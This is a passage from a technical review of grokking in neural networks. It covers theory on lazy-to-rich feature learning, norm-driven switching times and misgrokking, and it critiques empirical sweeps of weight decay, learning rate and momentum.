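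In this transformer, then, the delay may be the time the network needs to build useful features and remove the rest, and it is probably not time spent waiting for the features to start changing. This would fit the run in which Nanda and colleagues saw the generalizing circuit grow for thousands of steps while test accuracy stayed low.

A small network with enlarged weights behaved more as Kumar and colleagues would expect. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 17, starting with weights five times the standard size. It fitted the training set after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Its features ∇f(w, x) changed substantially between step 2,000 and the end of the delay. But this was a single run, and because the comparison starts after the network had fitted its data, it does not show that the features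 stayed fixed before step 2,000.

### Models that grok without learning features

Some models grok even though their features cannot change. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear student to copy a linear teacher from N random inputs with d numbers each. If Δ is the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's, the training loss is ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, and the test loss is |Δ|².

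The training inputs vary less in some directions than in others, purely by chance. Errors in those directions add little to the training loss but count fully toward the test loss, and gradient descent corrects them slowly. The test loss therefore lags behind. If a prediction counts as correct when its squared error is below some small threshold, test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy. For r = d/N below 1 and a strict threshold, the delay without weight decay is about

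ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

At η = 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 steps for r = 0.9. The way the student learns does not change when its accuracy jumps. Multiplying its starting weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2 on average, which has the same effect as a stricter threshold for accuracy. In this model, a larger initialization therefore makes predictions count as correct later, without changing how the student learns.

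Kumar and colleagues had raised a similar concern about the teacher–student experiment in which Liu and colleagues induced grokking. The training and test losses fell together in that experiment, and whether the accuracy curves showed grokking depended on the threshold. Kumar and colleagues therefore prefer to define grokking by the loss. Under their definition, the training loss falls while the test loss stays level or rises, and the test loss falls only later. When r is below 1, both losses in Levi and colleagues' model fall from the start, so the model groks in accuracy but does not meet this stricter definition.

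Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) give a later counterexample that is harder to dismiss. *To Grok Grokking* studies ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, using m fixed features and a smaller number n of training examples. The examples determine the weights only in some directions. In the remaining directions the training loss has no gradient, so the random starting weights shrink only through weight decay, which multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step. Until they decay, these leftover weights worsen predictions on new examples without affecting predictions on the training examples.

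Suppose n = 100 and m = 1,000, the correct output is always zero, and the features vary equally in all directions. About 90% of the initial squared weight lies in directions outside the span of the training data, so the training loss can fall to zero while the test loss falls by only about 10%.

Xu and colleagues prove that the model fits its data early, generalizes badly for a long time and eventually generalizes well. The proof covers any target the features can express, provided n is large enough, m is sufficiently larger than n, and λ is positive but small. In their standard experiment, with η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and a loss threshold of 0.01, their bounds imply that the model fits the data within roughly 1,500 steps and generalizes no earlier than about step 12,000.

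Their lower bound on the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ and grows with the logarithm of the initialization scale. Liu and colleagues derived the same dependence from a critical norm, and Kumar and colleagues attribute the 1/λ part to the changing kernel. This model has the same dependence but no critical norm to cross and no features to learn, so finding the pattern in a neural network does little to show which explanation is right. In this model, initialization scale and weight decay affect only when generalization happens, as long as λ is positive and small, but at λ = 0 the leftover weights never disappear.

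*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes, another kind of model without a neural network's layers. It also reports that adding irrelevant input dimensions can lengthen the delay. This would be expected if the delay came from weights that the training data barely constrain.

Grokking therefore does not require a transition from lazy to rich training. But leftover weights cannot fully explain grokking on modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network whose initial kernel treats all the symbols alike must change its features at some point to reach a low squared error, unless it trains on a large enough share of the addition table.

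It is harder to prove that late feature learning causes the delay. Xu and colleagues tried and failed to prove it for a two-layer network whose correct output is always zero. Theory shows that each hidden unit stays close to its starting weights while the network is lazy, but this doesn't rule out good generalization during that time, because many tiny changes could still add up to the right function.

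## What has been proved about when the switch happens?

A lazy network might still generalize, so a proof that generalization comes late has to identify the function the network computes while it is lazy. Lyu and colleagues did this for networks with large starting weights and weak decay. They proved that such a network acts as a kernel predictor until shortly before time (ln α)/λ, and that soon after that time it nearly meets a standard condition for fitting the data with the smallest possible weight norm. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) later described the slow part of training without requiring large weights.

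### A theorem for large weights and weak decay

Lyu and colleagues start training from αw̄, where w̄ is a fixed list of weights and α is large. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps. They make four assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous, with L layers, and its output changes smoothly with the weights.
- The initial output is zero on every input.
- The weight decay λ is positive and shrinks like a power of 1/α as α grows.
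- The starting features ∇f(w̄, x) are enough to fit the training data. In classification, some linear classifier on these features must separate the two classes. In regression, the features of the training examples must be linearly independent.

At time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ, where c is any small fraction such as 0.1, a network trained to tell two classes apart computes the same classifier as a kernel support vector machine in the limit of large α. This is the linear classifier on the starting features with the largest margin on the training examples.

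At some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, the direction of the weights comes close to satisfying the first-order conditions for a different problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(w, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. In a homogeneous network, minimizing the norm at a fixed margin amounts to maximizing the margin at a fixed norm. For regression, the early solution is the smallest-norm linear fit on the starting features, and the late problem has the constraint f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ.

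The early solution fits the data with the smallest change in the direction of the weights, while the late solution fits it with the smallest weights.

### How the weights can shrink while the network stays lazy

The usual argument for lazy training requires the weights to stay close to where they started. Weight decay rules that out here, because it can shrink them a hundredfold before the network changes its features. The main step in the proof by Lyu and colleagues is that the weights shrink but hardly turn:

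w(t) ≈ αe^(−λt) w̄

Write b for the current scale αe^(−λt), and write the weights as b(w̄ + δ), where δ is the small change in direction. Because the network is homogeneous and its output at w̄ is zero,

f(w, x) = b^L f(w̄ + δ, x) ≈ b^L ∇f(w̄, x)·δ.

The factor b^L amplifies small changes in direction. In a two-layer network, a δ of about 0.0001 is enough to produce outputs of ordinary size when b = 100, and about 0.01 is enough when b = 10. As b approaches 1, δ has to be as large as w̄, so the linear approximation fails and the features change. The scale b reaches 1 at t = (ln α)/λ.

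Classification networks leave the lazy regime slightly earlier, because their logits have to keep growing to make the loss as small as λ allows. Lyu and colleagues put the end of the lazy regime at a norm of order (ln(1/λ))^(1/L). Once the norm has fallen that far, the network reaches the late solution in little time compared with how long the norm took to fall.

The switching time has the same form as the one Liu and colleagues derived from a critical norm, and the norm falls to a particular level before the network switches. At that level the network stops being lazy, and the level depends on how large an output the task requires. In this setting, the norm matters because it controls how lazy the network is.

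### The switch time in numbers

For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch comes at

t = ln(100)/0.001 ≈ 4,605,

or about 460,500 steps at η = 0.01. Squaring α to 10,000 doubles ln α and moves the switch to 9,210. Halving λ instead has exactly the same effect. Doing both gives 18,421. A network that starts with weights a hundred times larger therefore waits no longer than one whose decay is half as strong.

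The formula is more useful for comparing runs than for predicting a single one, because α is defined only relative to w̄. Choosing a w̄ ten times smaller makes α ten times larger for the same starting weights, which raises the predicted time by 2.3/λ. This increase becomes negligible relative to the predicted time as α goes to infinity, but at α = 100 it is half of that time.

The formula also has no term for the amount of data, which strongly affects the delay in experiments. The measured delay can depend on weight decay more weakly than 1/λ. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fitted λ^(−0.64) across 384 configurations.

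### From many small weights to a few large ones

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a diagonal linear network, which has two weights, u_k and v_k, for each input number x_k:

f(x) = Σ (u_k² − v_k²) x_k

The output is linear in x, with effective weights q_k = u_k² − v_k². All the u_k and v_k start at α, so every q_k starts at zero.

This network is simple enough to follow the switch directly. The gradient of the training loss raises u_k by the same percentage as it lowers v_k, or the reverse, so it leaves their product unchanged. Only weight decay shrinks the product, which means that u_k v_k = b² at all times, with b = αe^(−λt) as before. It follows that

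u_k² + v_k² = √(q_k² + 4b⁴).

Weight decay penalizes the left side. While b² is much larger than q_k, the right side is about 2b² + q_k²/(4b²), so the penalty grows with the square of q_k. Splitting one effective weight equally between two inputs then halves its contribution to the penalty, which favors solutions that give small weights to many inputs. Once b² is much smaller than q_k, the penalty is about |q_k|. Splitting a weight no longer reduces the penalty, and solutions that use only a few inputs gain the advantage.

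In the theorem's terms, the early classifier maximizes the margin relative to the L2 norm of the q_k (the square root of the sum of their squares). The best solution to the late problem maximizes the margin relative to their L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values).

A task with few relevant inputs should therefore produce grokking. Lyu and colleagues generated 256 examples, each a list of 100,000 random values of 1 or −1, with a label that depended on only three of those values. They used weight decay λ = 0.001 and a starting norm of 128. The network quickly fitted the training set but failed on new examples, and much later its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

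Standard bounds make this plausible. With k relevant inputs out of d, the L2 classifier needs at most on the order of kd examples, here 300,000. The L1 classifier needs on the order of k² ln d, or about 100. These figures leave out constants, though, and with them included, the bound for the L1 classifier allows an error above 100% at 256 examples. The theory therefore does not guarantee the perfect test accuracy seen in the experiment.

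The starting norm of 128 is spread over 200,000 equal weights, so each weight starts at about 0.29. Taken literally, this makes α less than 1 and the predicted switching time negative. The network nevertheless starts out lazy because the fit is spread across 100,000 inputs, so each q_k can stay tiny. Width had the same effect in Nam and colleagues' toy model.

The same equations show how sharp the switch is. Whatever the value of α, b² takes ln(100)/(2λ), or about 2.3/λ, to fall from ten times some q_k to a tenth of it. At α = 100, that is half of the 4.6/λ the formula gives for the whole wait. For the fall to take a tenth of the wait, α would have to be 10¹⁰. Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch is sharp relative to the time before it, but this holds only for very large α. In ordinary runs, some of the suddenness must have another source, such as measuring accuracy, which can jump while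 the weights change gradually.

### Completing a multiplication table

In the second demonstration, a regression task, the network has to fill in a symmetric matrix W from some of its entries. It represents W as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices that both start at α times the identity matrix.

With this initialization, the neural tangent kernel between two different cells is zero unless they are mirror images of each other, so in the lazy regime the network is a lookup table. Lyu and colleagues proved that it fits the observed entries and predicts 0 for all the others.

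The late problem minimizes the sum of the squared entries of U and V. Its solution has the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of W. Minimizing the nuclear norm tends to produce tables of low rank, in which a few rows determine all the others. A multiplication table has rank one, since every row is a multiple of the same row.

For the experiment, Lyu and colleagues used a 97 × 97 table with entries ij/97². They trained on a random 5% of the cells, about 470, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The training loss fell within about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of about four but much closer to when the test loss dropped than to when the training loss fell.

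Minimizing the norm recovers the right table only if the training data include enough of its entries. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 multiplication table with the entries for 1 × 2, 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 missing. The correct values, 2, 4 and 9, give the only rank-one table that fits the rest, and its nuclear norm is 14. But filling the gaps with 2.5, 5 and 6 lowers the nuclear norm to about 13.5, so minimizing it exactly would give wrong answers.

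For large tables of low rank, Lyu and colleagues proved a stronger result than their general theorem. If the starting weights also contain a little random noise, gradient flow eventually reaches a global minimum of the loss with weight decay, and the resulting table is close to the true one when λ is small. This result requires on the order of d(ln d)² observed entries for a d × d table whose information is spread evenly over its rows. For d = 97, that is about 2,000 entries, ignoring constant factors, so the proof probably doesn't cover the run with 470 entries. The proof also gives no upper limit on training time.

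### Modular addition

The third demonstration is the modular addition run from earlier, in which raising α from 1 to 100 delayed the jump in test accuracy. At that run's learning rate and weight decay, the formula predicts an extra delay of ln(100)/(ηλ), or about 23 million steps. It predicts no delay for α = 1, since ln 1 = 0, but the network grokked there too, so a standard initialization for a network with 1,024 hidden units evidently doesn't correspond to zero delay.

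The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because its ReLU activations are not smooth and it chooses among 97 answers instead of two. Lyu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to non-smooth activations. They also cite Morwani and colleagues, who assumed that training ends at the maximum margin and derived formulas for the weights of two-layer networks on such tasks. The experiment confirms the direction of both effects, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the diagonal network, where both the early and the late solution are known.

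### Misgrokking

In the sparse classification task, the late solution was better because only three inputs mattered. Lyu and colleagues reasoned that a task suited to the early solution should show the opposite pattern, and they built one.

They drew a random direction w* and 32 random points, and labeled each point by its side of the plane perpendicular to w*. They then moved every point 12.5 units farther from the plane, leaving a gap 25 units wide between the classes. Because w* is random, the correct rule depends a little on every input. It has a large margin in the L2 sense but not necessarily in the L1 sense.

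The same kind of diagonal network soon classified both the training set and new examples perfectly. After much more training on the same data, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level expected from guessing. This is called misgrokking. The network moved from a classifier that uses many inputs to one that relies on fewer, and the 32 training examples were too few to reveal the mistake.

In both tasks, initialization scale and weight decay determined when the network switched solutions, but the data determined whether the switch improved generalization. Training the second network for longer in the hope of grokking would have ruined its generalization.

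*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result for solutions that all fit the training data exactly but minimize different norms. As the choice of norm changes, the solution goes abruptly from recovering the target exactly to being no better than a trivial predictor. A small weight norm is therefore not enough to tell whether a network generalizes, because its effect on the function depends on the architecture. In a diagonal network, a small weight norm means the function uses few inputs, and in the table-filling network it means low rank.

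### Drifting along the set of solutions

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues describes the network just before and just after the switch. Boursier and colleagues describe the path in between. They keep the starting weights fixed, at any size, and let λ tend to zero in

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss without weight decay. They proved that training then separates into a fast stage and a slow one.

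In the fast stage, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without decay and approach a set of points where the gradient of F is zero. In an overparameterized network, these points form a continuous surface. The fast stage ends after a time of order ln(1/λ), and the weights then drift along the surface on a time scale of 1/λ. Weight decay pulls them straight toward zero, but the gradient of F cancels any part of that pull that would take them off the surface, so they move along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

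*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) makes the same claim about the slow stage and illustrates it with a linear model that has three weights and must learn to add three numbers from a single example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The model fits this example whenever w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3, which describes a plane. Suppose the weights start at (5, 1, 0). The fast stage moves them to the nearest point on the plane, (4, 0, −1). The model now gets its training example right but would answer 4 for 1 + 0 + 0. The slow stage moves the weights along the plane to the point closest to zero, (1, 1, 1), which is the correct rule for addition.

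With the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)², the error on the training example shrinks at a rate of 3 + λ, while the distance along the plane shrinks at a rate of λ. For λ = 0.001, the distance shrinks about 3,000 times more slowly than the error. The time this slow stage takes also grows with the logarithm of the initialization scale, as in the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues. The general theorem of Boursier and colleagues gives only the factor 1/λ.

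Their result also shows that weight decay can affect the final solution as well as its timing. If λ goes to zero before training time goes to infinity, the weights stop where the fast stage ends. If training time goes to infinity first and λ then goes to zero, the weights end at a low-norm point, which is usually different. Making a very small positive λ smaller delays the drift but barely changes where it leads, whereas setting λ to exactly zero removes the drift.

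Boursier and colleagues observed both stages when they trained a network with λ = 0.001 to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three from half its entries. The network fitted these entries by about time 1, with many large singular values. Around time 100, all but three of the singular values began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the network had recovered the true matrix. The change was therefore spread over a hundredfold range of time around 1/λ = 1,000, and it looks sudden mainly on a logarithmic axis. They also trained a diagonal network on 12 points with λ = 0.0001. It fitted the points by about time 100 and reached the solution with the smallest norm by about time 100,000. Its starting weights had a modest variance of 0.1, so this kind of delay does not require an unusually large initialization.

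### Where the drift theorem applies

The proof requires a smooth loss and assumes that the weights would stay bounded if training continued without decay. Squared loss usually meets the second condition. But once a classifier can separate its training data perfectly, cross-entropy without decay makes the weights grow forever, so they never reach a surface of zero-gradient points. The proof therefore doesn't cover the transformer of Nanda and colleagues or most other experiments on modular arithmetic. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues does cover perfectly separable classification, but only for two classes, homogeneous networks and very large α.

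The theorem also assumes that the surface is smooth and that the loss curves upward at some minimum rate in every direction leading off it. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because they have kinks, but Boursier and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on 10 points.

In diagonal networks and matrix completion, the surface is smooth only after removing certain points, such as those where some weights are exactly zero. The removed points include sparse and low-rank solutions. The theorem therefore describes how the weights drift toward these solutions while they are still some distance away, but it doesn't prove that the weights reach them. Boursier and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

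### From a small norm to good generalization

Lyu et al. and Boursier et al. prove that the weights approach points where, to first order, no small change can lower the norm while still fitting the data. Under mild assumptions, every global minimum of the norm meets this first-order condition, but local minima and saddle points can also meet it.

The diagonal network has first-order points that do no better than chance on new examples. The effect of u_k on the output is proportional to u_k itself, so a weight at exactly zero has no gradient. The first-order conditions can therefore hold when the weights of the three relevant inputs are all zero and the network separates its 256 training examples as efficiently as possible using the other 99,997 inputs. Training that starts from large, equal weights seems unlikely to end at such a point, and in the experiment it did not. Lyu and colleagues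 expect that global optimality can be proved for this network, but their theorem doesn't exclude this outcome. It also guarantees only that the weights come close to a first-order point at some moment after the switch, not that they stay there. Boursier and colleagues partly fill this gap by proving that, for small λ, the final weights lie close to first-order points.

Even a proof that the solution is globally optimal would not show that it generalizes. Boursier and colleagues say explicitly that their result is about optimization and doesn't imply a lower test loss. They connect it to generalization by arguing that small norms often go together with good generalization. But in the three-weight model, the single training example would be the same if the true rule were y = 3x₁, and a model that started with the correct weights (3, 0, 0) would then drift away from them to (1, 1, 1).

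A full proof of grokking therefore needs assumptions about the task as well as the training method, and the ridge regression proof by Xu and colleagues makes both kinds. For neural networks, *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for generalization to improve. If a nearly homogeneous network spends long enough close to the global minima of its training loss, a measure of oscillation within each layer decays, which supports this improvement. But the result assumes that training reaches that region and stays there.

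*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves grokking in another model, where generalization can come late even without weight decay. The strength of regularization determines whether that model can reach a given level of test performance at all.

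## How much weight decay is enough, and how much is too much?

In theory, when weight decay λ is small but positive, the delay between memorizing and generalizing is proportional to 1/λ. Training ends before the network generalizes if λ is too small, and the network can't fit its training data if λ is too large. Networks grok in the range between. In published sweeps, the lower end of this range varies from 0.00005 to about 1. Much of this variation comes from differences in optimizer, learning rate, amount of data and number of training steps.

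### Eight strengths on one task

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table for p = 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. They tried eight values of the weight decay λ, with ten random starts for each.

| λ | Runs that generalized | Mean steps to generalize | Delay × λ | Delay × λ, divided by the log norm ratio |
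|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 1,070 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

The two failures at the top of the table don't show that those networks were unable to generalize, because the runs stopped after 15,000 steps. If the delay grows as 1/λ, a run at λ = 0.01 needs about 120,000 steps and a run at λ = 0.001 needs about 1.2 million. At λ = 0.01, the weights were already shrinking. Their squared norm fell by 19% between fitting the data and the end of the run, while decay alone would have lowered it by about 25%.

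### Does the norm ratio improve the prediction?

Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the delay:

delay ∝ (1/(ηλ)) · ln(‖w_fit‖²/‖w_gen‖²)

Here w_fit are the weights when the network has fitted its training data, and w_gen are the weights after it has generalized. This formula is close to that of Liu and colleagues, but it uses two measured norms instead of a starting norm and a critical norm.

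If the formula is right, multiplying the delay by λ and dividing by the logarithm should give the same number at every λ. In the last column of the table, this adjusted time instead falls steadily from 625 to 434, a drop of about 30%. Multiplying the delay by λ alone gives a more nearly constant result, so the plain 1/λ law fits this sweep better than the law with the norm correction.

Truong and colleagues note that the total time to generalize fell only sixfold when λ rose tenfold, and they attribute the shortfall to the norms. But the logarithm rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.28, which makes the shortfall harder to explain. A simpler explanation is that the total includes the time spent fitting the training data, roughly 600 steps at λ = 0.1 and 1,100 at λ = 1. The delay itself, which excludes that time, fell about twelvefold.

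The formula does get the size of the delay about right. Decay alone multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ, at each step, so the adjusted time should be 1/(2η) = 500, in the middle of the measured values. They also found that the squared norm approached its final level at a rate of about 0.0014 per step when ηλ was 0.001, and inferred that AdamW speeds up the decay by about 40%. But because of the same factor of two, decay alone would give a rate of 0.002. The norm therefore fell more slowly than it would under decay alone, as it should if the gradient of the training loss opposes the decay.

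In another test, λ stayed at 1 while p ranged from 53 to 127. The measured and predicted delays were strongly correlated (0.91), but the average measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted delay by a factor of only 1.7. Half of a larger table contains more training examples, but the formula accounts for data only through the norms.

### A threshold that moves with the step budget

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, used the same task, share of the table and optimizer settings, but a four-layer transformer with 0.82 million weights. Verma estimated from 210 runs that the boundary between memorizing and grokking is at λ = 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.020).

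This fits the first sweep better than it seems to. At λ = 0.1, Verma's networks generalized after 1,090 passes through the training data, or about 10,000 steps, close to the 12,700 steps in the table. If the time is proportional to 1/λ, the same network needs 10,900 passes at λ = 0.01, so runs limited to 10,000 passes should show a threshold near λ = 0.011. Verma ran such a set on four arithmetic operations and got thresholds of 0.0077 for the small transformer and 0.0128 for one with 19 million weights.

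Verma also derives a threshold from the rate at which AdamW shrinks the weights. This threshold is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the number of training steps, so doubling the steps should halve it. The value 0.0158 is therefore the weakest decay that works within a particular number of steps.

The fully connected networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* show most clearly how the step budget affects whether a network generalizes. These four-layer networks were trained on 20% of the table for up to 400,000 steps, using gradient descent with momentum. The average delay was 220,000 steps at λ = 0.0001, about 45,000 at 0.0005 and about 25,000 at 0.001, so it was roughly proportional to 1/λ. At λ = 0.00005, the predicted delay is therefore about 440,000 steps, slightly more than the budget, and one run in three generalized in time, after a delay of 388,000 steps.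 At λ = 0.00001, the predicted delay is 2.2 million steps, and no run generalized.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* puts the boundary far higher, near λ = 1. In its sweep of two-hidden-layer networks trained with AdamW, nearly all settings with λ of 1 or more led to generalization, compared with fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1. The paper conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable below the boundary, so more training would not help. Its runs can't show this because they all stopped at 150,000 steps. In experiments by Truong and colleagues and by Verma, however, transformers generalized reliably at λ = 0.1.

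Two differences in set-up could account for much of the gap. The first is that some of the runs in that sweep used only 30% of the table. In the paper, the time to generalize scales as the share of data to the power −2.04, so going from 50% to 30% nearly triples it. The second is the type of network. For addition with 10,000 passes, Verma found a threshold of 0.051 for a fully connected network, several times the value for a transformer. If the higher threshold reflects a proportionally longer delay, the two factors together would turn 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 into about 180,000, past the limit of 150,000.

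### Why the exponents disagree

The sweeps also differ in how steeply the time falls as λ rises. Theory gives an exponent of −1, but Verma fits −0.76 and *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits −0.64.

Both of these fits use the total time to generalize, which includes the time needed to fit the data. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, the total times between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 give an exponent of −0.78, while the delays give −1.09. The curve for total time is flatter because the time needed to fit the data does not shrink as λ grows.

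Both fits use only runs that generalized within the budget, which flattens the trend further. At low λ, this excludes the slowest runs, so the average time to generalize looks shorter than it is.

Verma's exponent also applies to a different quantity, λ minus the threshold of 0.0158, on the assumption that the time becomes infinite at the threshold. Between λ = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, for example, λ grows fivefold but the difference grows twentyfold, so times that followed an exact 1/λ law would give an exponent of only about −0.54. If the threshold merely reflects the budget, there is no reason to subtract it.

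### The learning rate does more than scale the decay

The measured delay depends on η differently than on λ, so the product ηλ alone does not determine it. Truong and colleagues kept λ at 1 and lowered the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. If only the product mattered, this twentyfold reduction should have made generalization take 20 times as long, but it took about 120 times as long, rising from 840 steps to 100,350. They report that a straight line in 1/η explains 92% of the variation, but that line gives negative times for the two largest learning rates.

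*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* finds the opposite deviation, with an exponent of only −0.50 for η. Its learning rates ran from 0.001 to 0.03, mostly higher than those of Truong and colleagues, so the effect of η may weaken as η grows. Changing η also changes the size of the loss-gradient step, while changing λ does not. The product ηλ is a reasonable first guess at the time scale when only λ varies, but a poor one across different learning rates.

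### Momentum and the two kinds of decay

Many optimizers use momentum, so each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous one. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* works out how this affects the delay before generalization in linear models with squared loss. The delay comes from leftover weights that only weight decay shrinks, as in the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues.

Suppose the decay takes the form of an L2 penalty inside the loss. Its pull at one step is ηλw. Momentum repeats this pull at later steps with strengths β, β², β³ and so on, and the total is

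ηλw · (1 + β + β² + …) = ηλw/(1 − β).

The number of steps needed to shrink a leftover component of the weights from size A to size ε is therefore about

((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · ln(A/ε),

as long as ηλ is much smaller than (1 − β)². With β = 0.9, the weights shrink ten times as fast as they would without momentum.

Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly, without entering the momentum, so the factor 1 − β disappears and the number of steps is about (1/(ηλ)) · ln(A/ε). In a simulation of the linear model with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, the weights shrank by 0.21% per step with an L2 penalty and by 0.01% with decoupled decay, a roughly twentyfold difference in speed at the same λ.

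The paper also tested the L2 version on its network for addition modulo 17. Across 27 combinations of η, λ and β, the runs that reached 90% test accuracy did so in a time almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. All the runs shared one initialization and one training set. The paper did not run this test for decoupled decay, and its proofs don't cover AdamW. AdamW's decay does not pass through the momentum, so the speed-up by 1/(1 − β) should not apply to it.

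### Architecture or regularization?

Comparing λ alone across architectures can mislead, because the learning rate and momentum also affect how fast decay shrinks the weights. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the best λ was 0.001 for the fully connected network and 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW, and the paper concludes that the transformer needs decay 5,000 times as strong. But the fully connected network used a learning rate (η) 30 times as high and momentum (β) of 0.9. If its decay was an L2 penalty, as in PyTorch's standard gradient descent, it shrank the weights by a fraction ηλ/(1 − β) = 0.0003 per step, and the transformer's decay of 0.005 per step was only about 17 times as strong.

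The paper's main claim is that regularization and optimization matter more than architecture. With the initial settings, the transformer's average delay was 1.11 times that of the fully connected network (50,800 steps versus 45,600). Tuning λ for each network raised the ratio to 1.90. Both ratios are small compared with the ninefold change that λ alone produced in the fully connected network.

However, the tuned comparison is less reliable than it looks. The transformer's best value, λ = 5, was chosen from three runs with an average delay of 24,000 steps, but five later runs at that value averaged 50,800, the same as at the original λ = 1. The ratio rose only because the fully connected network got faster. For the transformer, the data don't establish that λ = 5 is better than λ = 1, and the delays show no clear 1/λ trend above λ = 0.5.

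Verma's thresholds differ by up to sevenfold between types of network trained for the same number of passes, which suggests a larger role for architecture. But Verma did not tune the other settings for each type.

### When decay prevents the network from fitting its data

A network with too little weight decay needs more time to generalize, but more time generally doesn't help a network with too much, because training no longer favors weights that fit the data.

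With plain gradient descent and an L2 penalty, too much weight decay can make the total loss lower at zero weights than at a solution that generalizes. A network with all its weights at zero gives every answer the same probability, so on addition modulo 97 its cross-entropy loss is ln 97, or about 4.6. The transformers that generalized at λ = 1 in the sweep by Truong and colleagues had a squared norm of about 270. At that λ, the penalty is half the squared norm, or 135, so their total loss would be much higher than that of a network with zero weights. When Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with gradient descent at λ = 1, all five networks shrank almost to zero without ever fitting the training data.

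AdamW can fit the data at the same λ because it rescales the gradient. A steady gradient moves each weight by about η per step, however small the gradient is, while decay shrinks the weight by ηλ|w|. The two balance when |w| is about 1/λ, so AdamW can sustain weights of up to roughly 1 at λ = 1, but only 0.1 at λ = 10. The learning rate cancels out, so it should matter much less at the upper end of the range than at the lower end, where it helps determine whether the network finishes in time.

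The sweeps with AdamW support this. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained a small network at a high learning rate of η = 0.03, and it grokked at λ = 2 but not at 10 or 50. Verma used η = 0.001 and found that networks grokked at λ = 2, while at λ = 10 all the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that control which inputs are combined) computed the same pattern. The upper limit on λ was therefore between 2 and 10 in both studies, whereas the two limits would differ by a factor of 30 if the product ηλ set them.

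The limit depends on the network. Most of Truong and colleagues' one-layer transformers failed to generalize at λ = 2. The three that succeeded had almost the same weight norm when they fitted the training data as when they generalized. They probably fitted the data very late and generalized at about the same time, which would be slow learning rather than grokking. At λ = 5, there is no sign that any of the ten transformers fitted the training data.

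The best weight decay can be close to the value at which training fails. For the fully connected networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, λ = 0.001 gave the shortest grokking delay, but at λ = 0.002 no network fitted its training data within 60,000 steps.

This also casts doubt on the paper's finding that four-layer networks fail to grok while two-layer networks usually succeed. Both trained at λ = 0.002. The two-layer networks fitted their training data within 2,000 steps, but the four-layer networks never did, so they could not go on to generalize after fitting it. With weaker decay, a higher learning rate and wider layers, all five four-layer networks grokked. Depth probably makes a network more sensitive to decay, because shrinking every layer by half reduces the output to a quarter in a two-layer network and a sixteenth in a four-layer one.

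The activation function also matters. The four-layer networks that failed used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. At the same λ, two of five networks generalized with ReLU and three of five with tanh, an S-shaped function.

Verma's largest transformer, with 12 layers and 85 million weights, collapsed at λ = 1, a value at which the smallest one grokked reliably. Its extra depth may be the reason. Verma tried only three values of λ at that size, too few to locate the upper limit on λ.

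## Why would weight decay favor the circuit that generalizes?

Weight decay shrinks the weights of both the memorizing and the generalizing circuit, so it can favor generalizing only if it weakens the memorizing circuit more. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that it does, because the generalizing circuit produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. A network that has already fitted its training data can then lower its total loss further by replacing the memorizing circuit with the generalizing one.

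### Circuit efficiency

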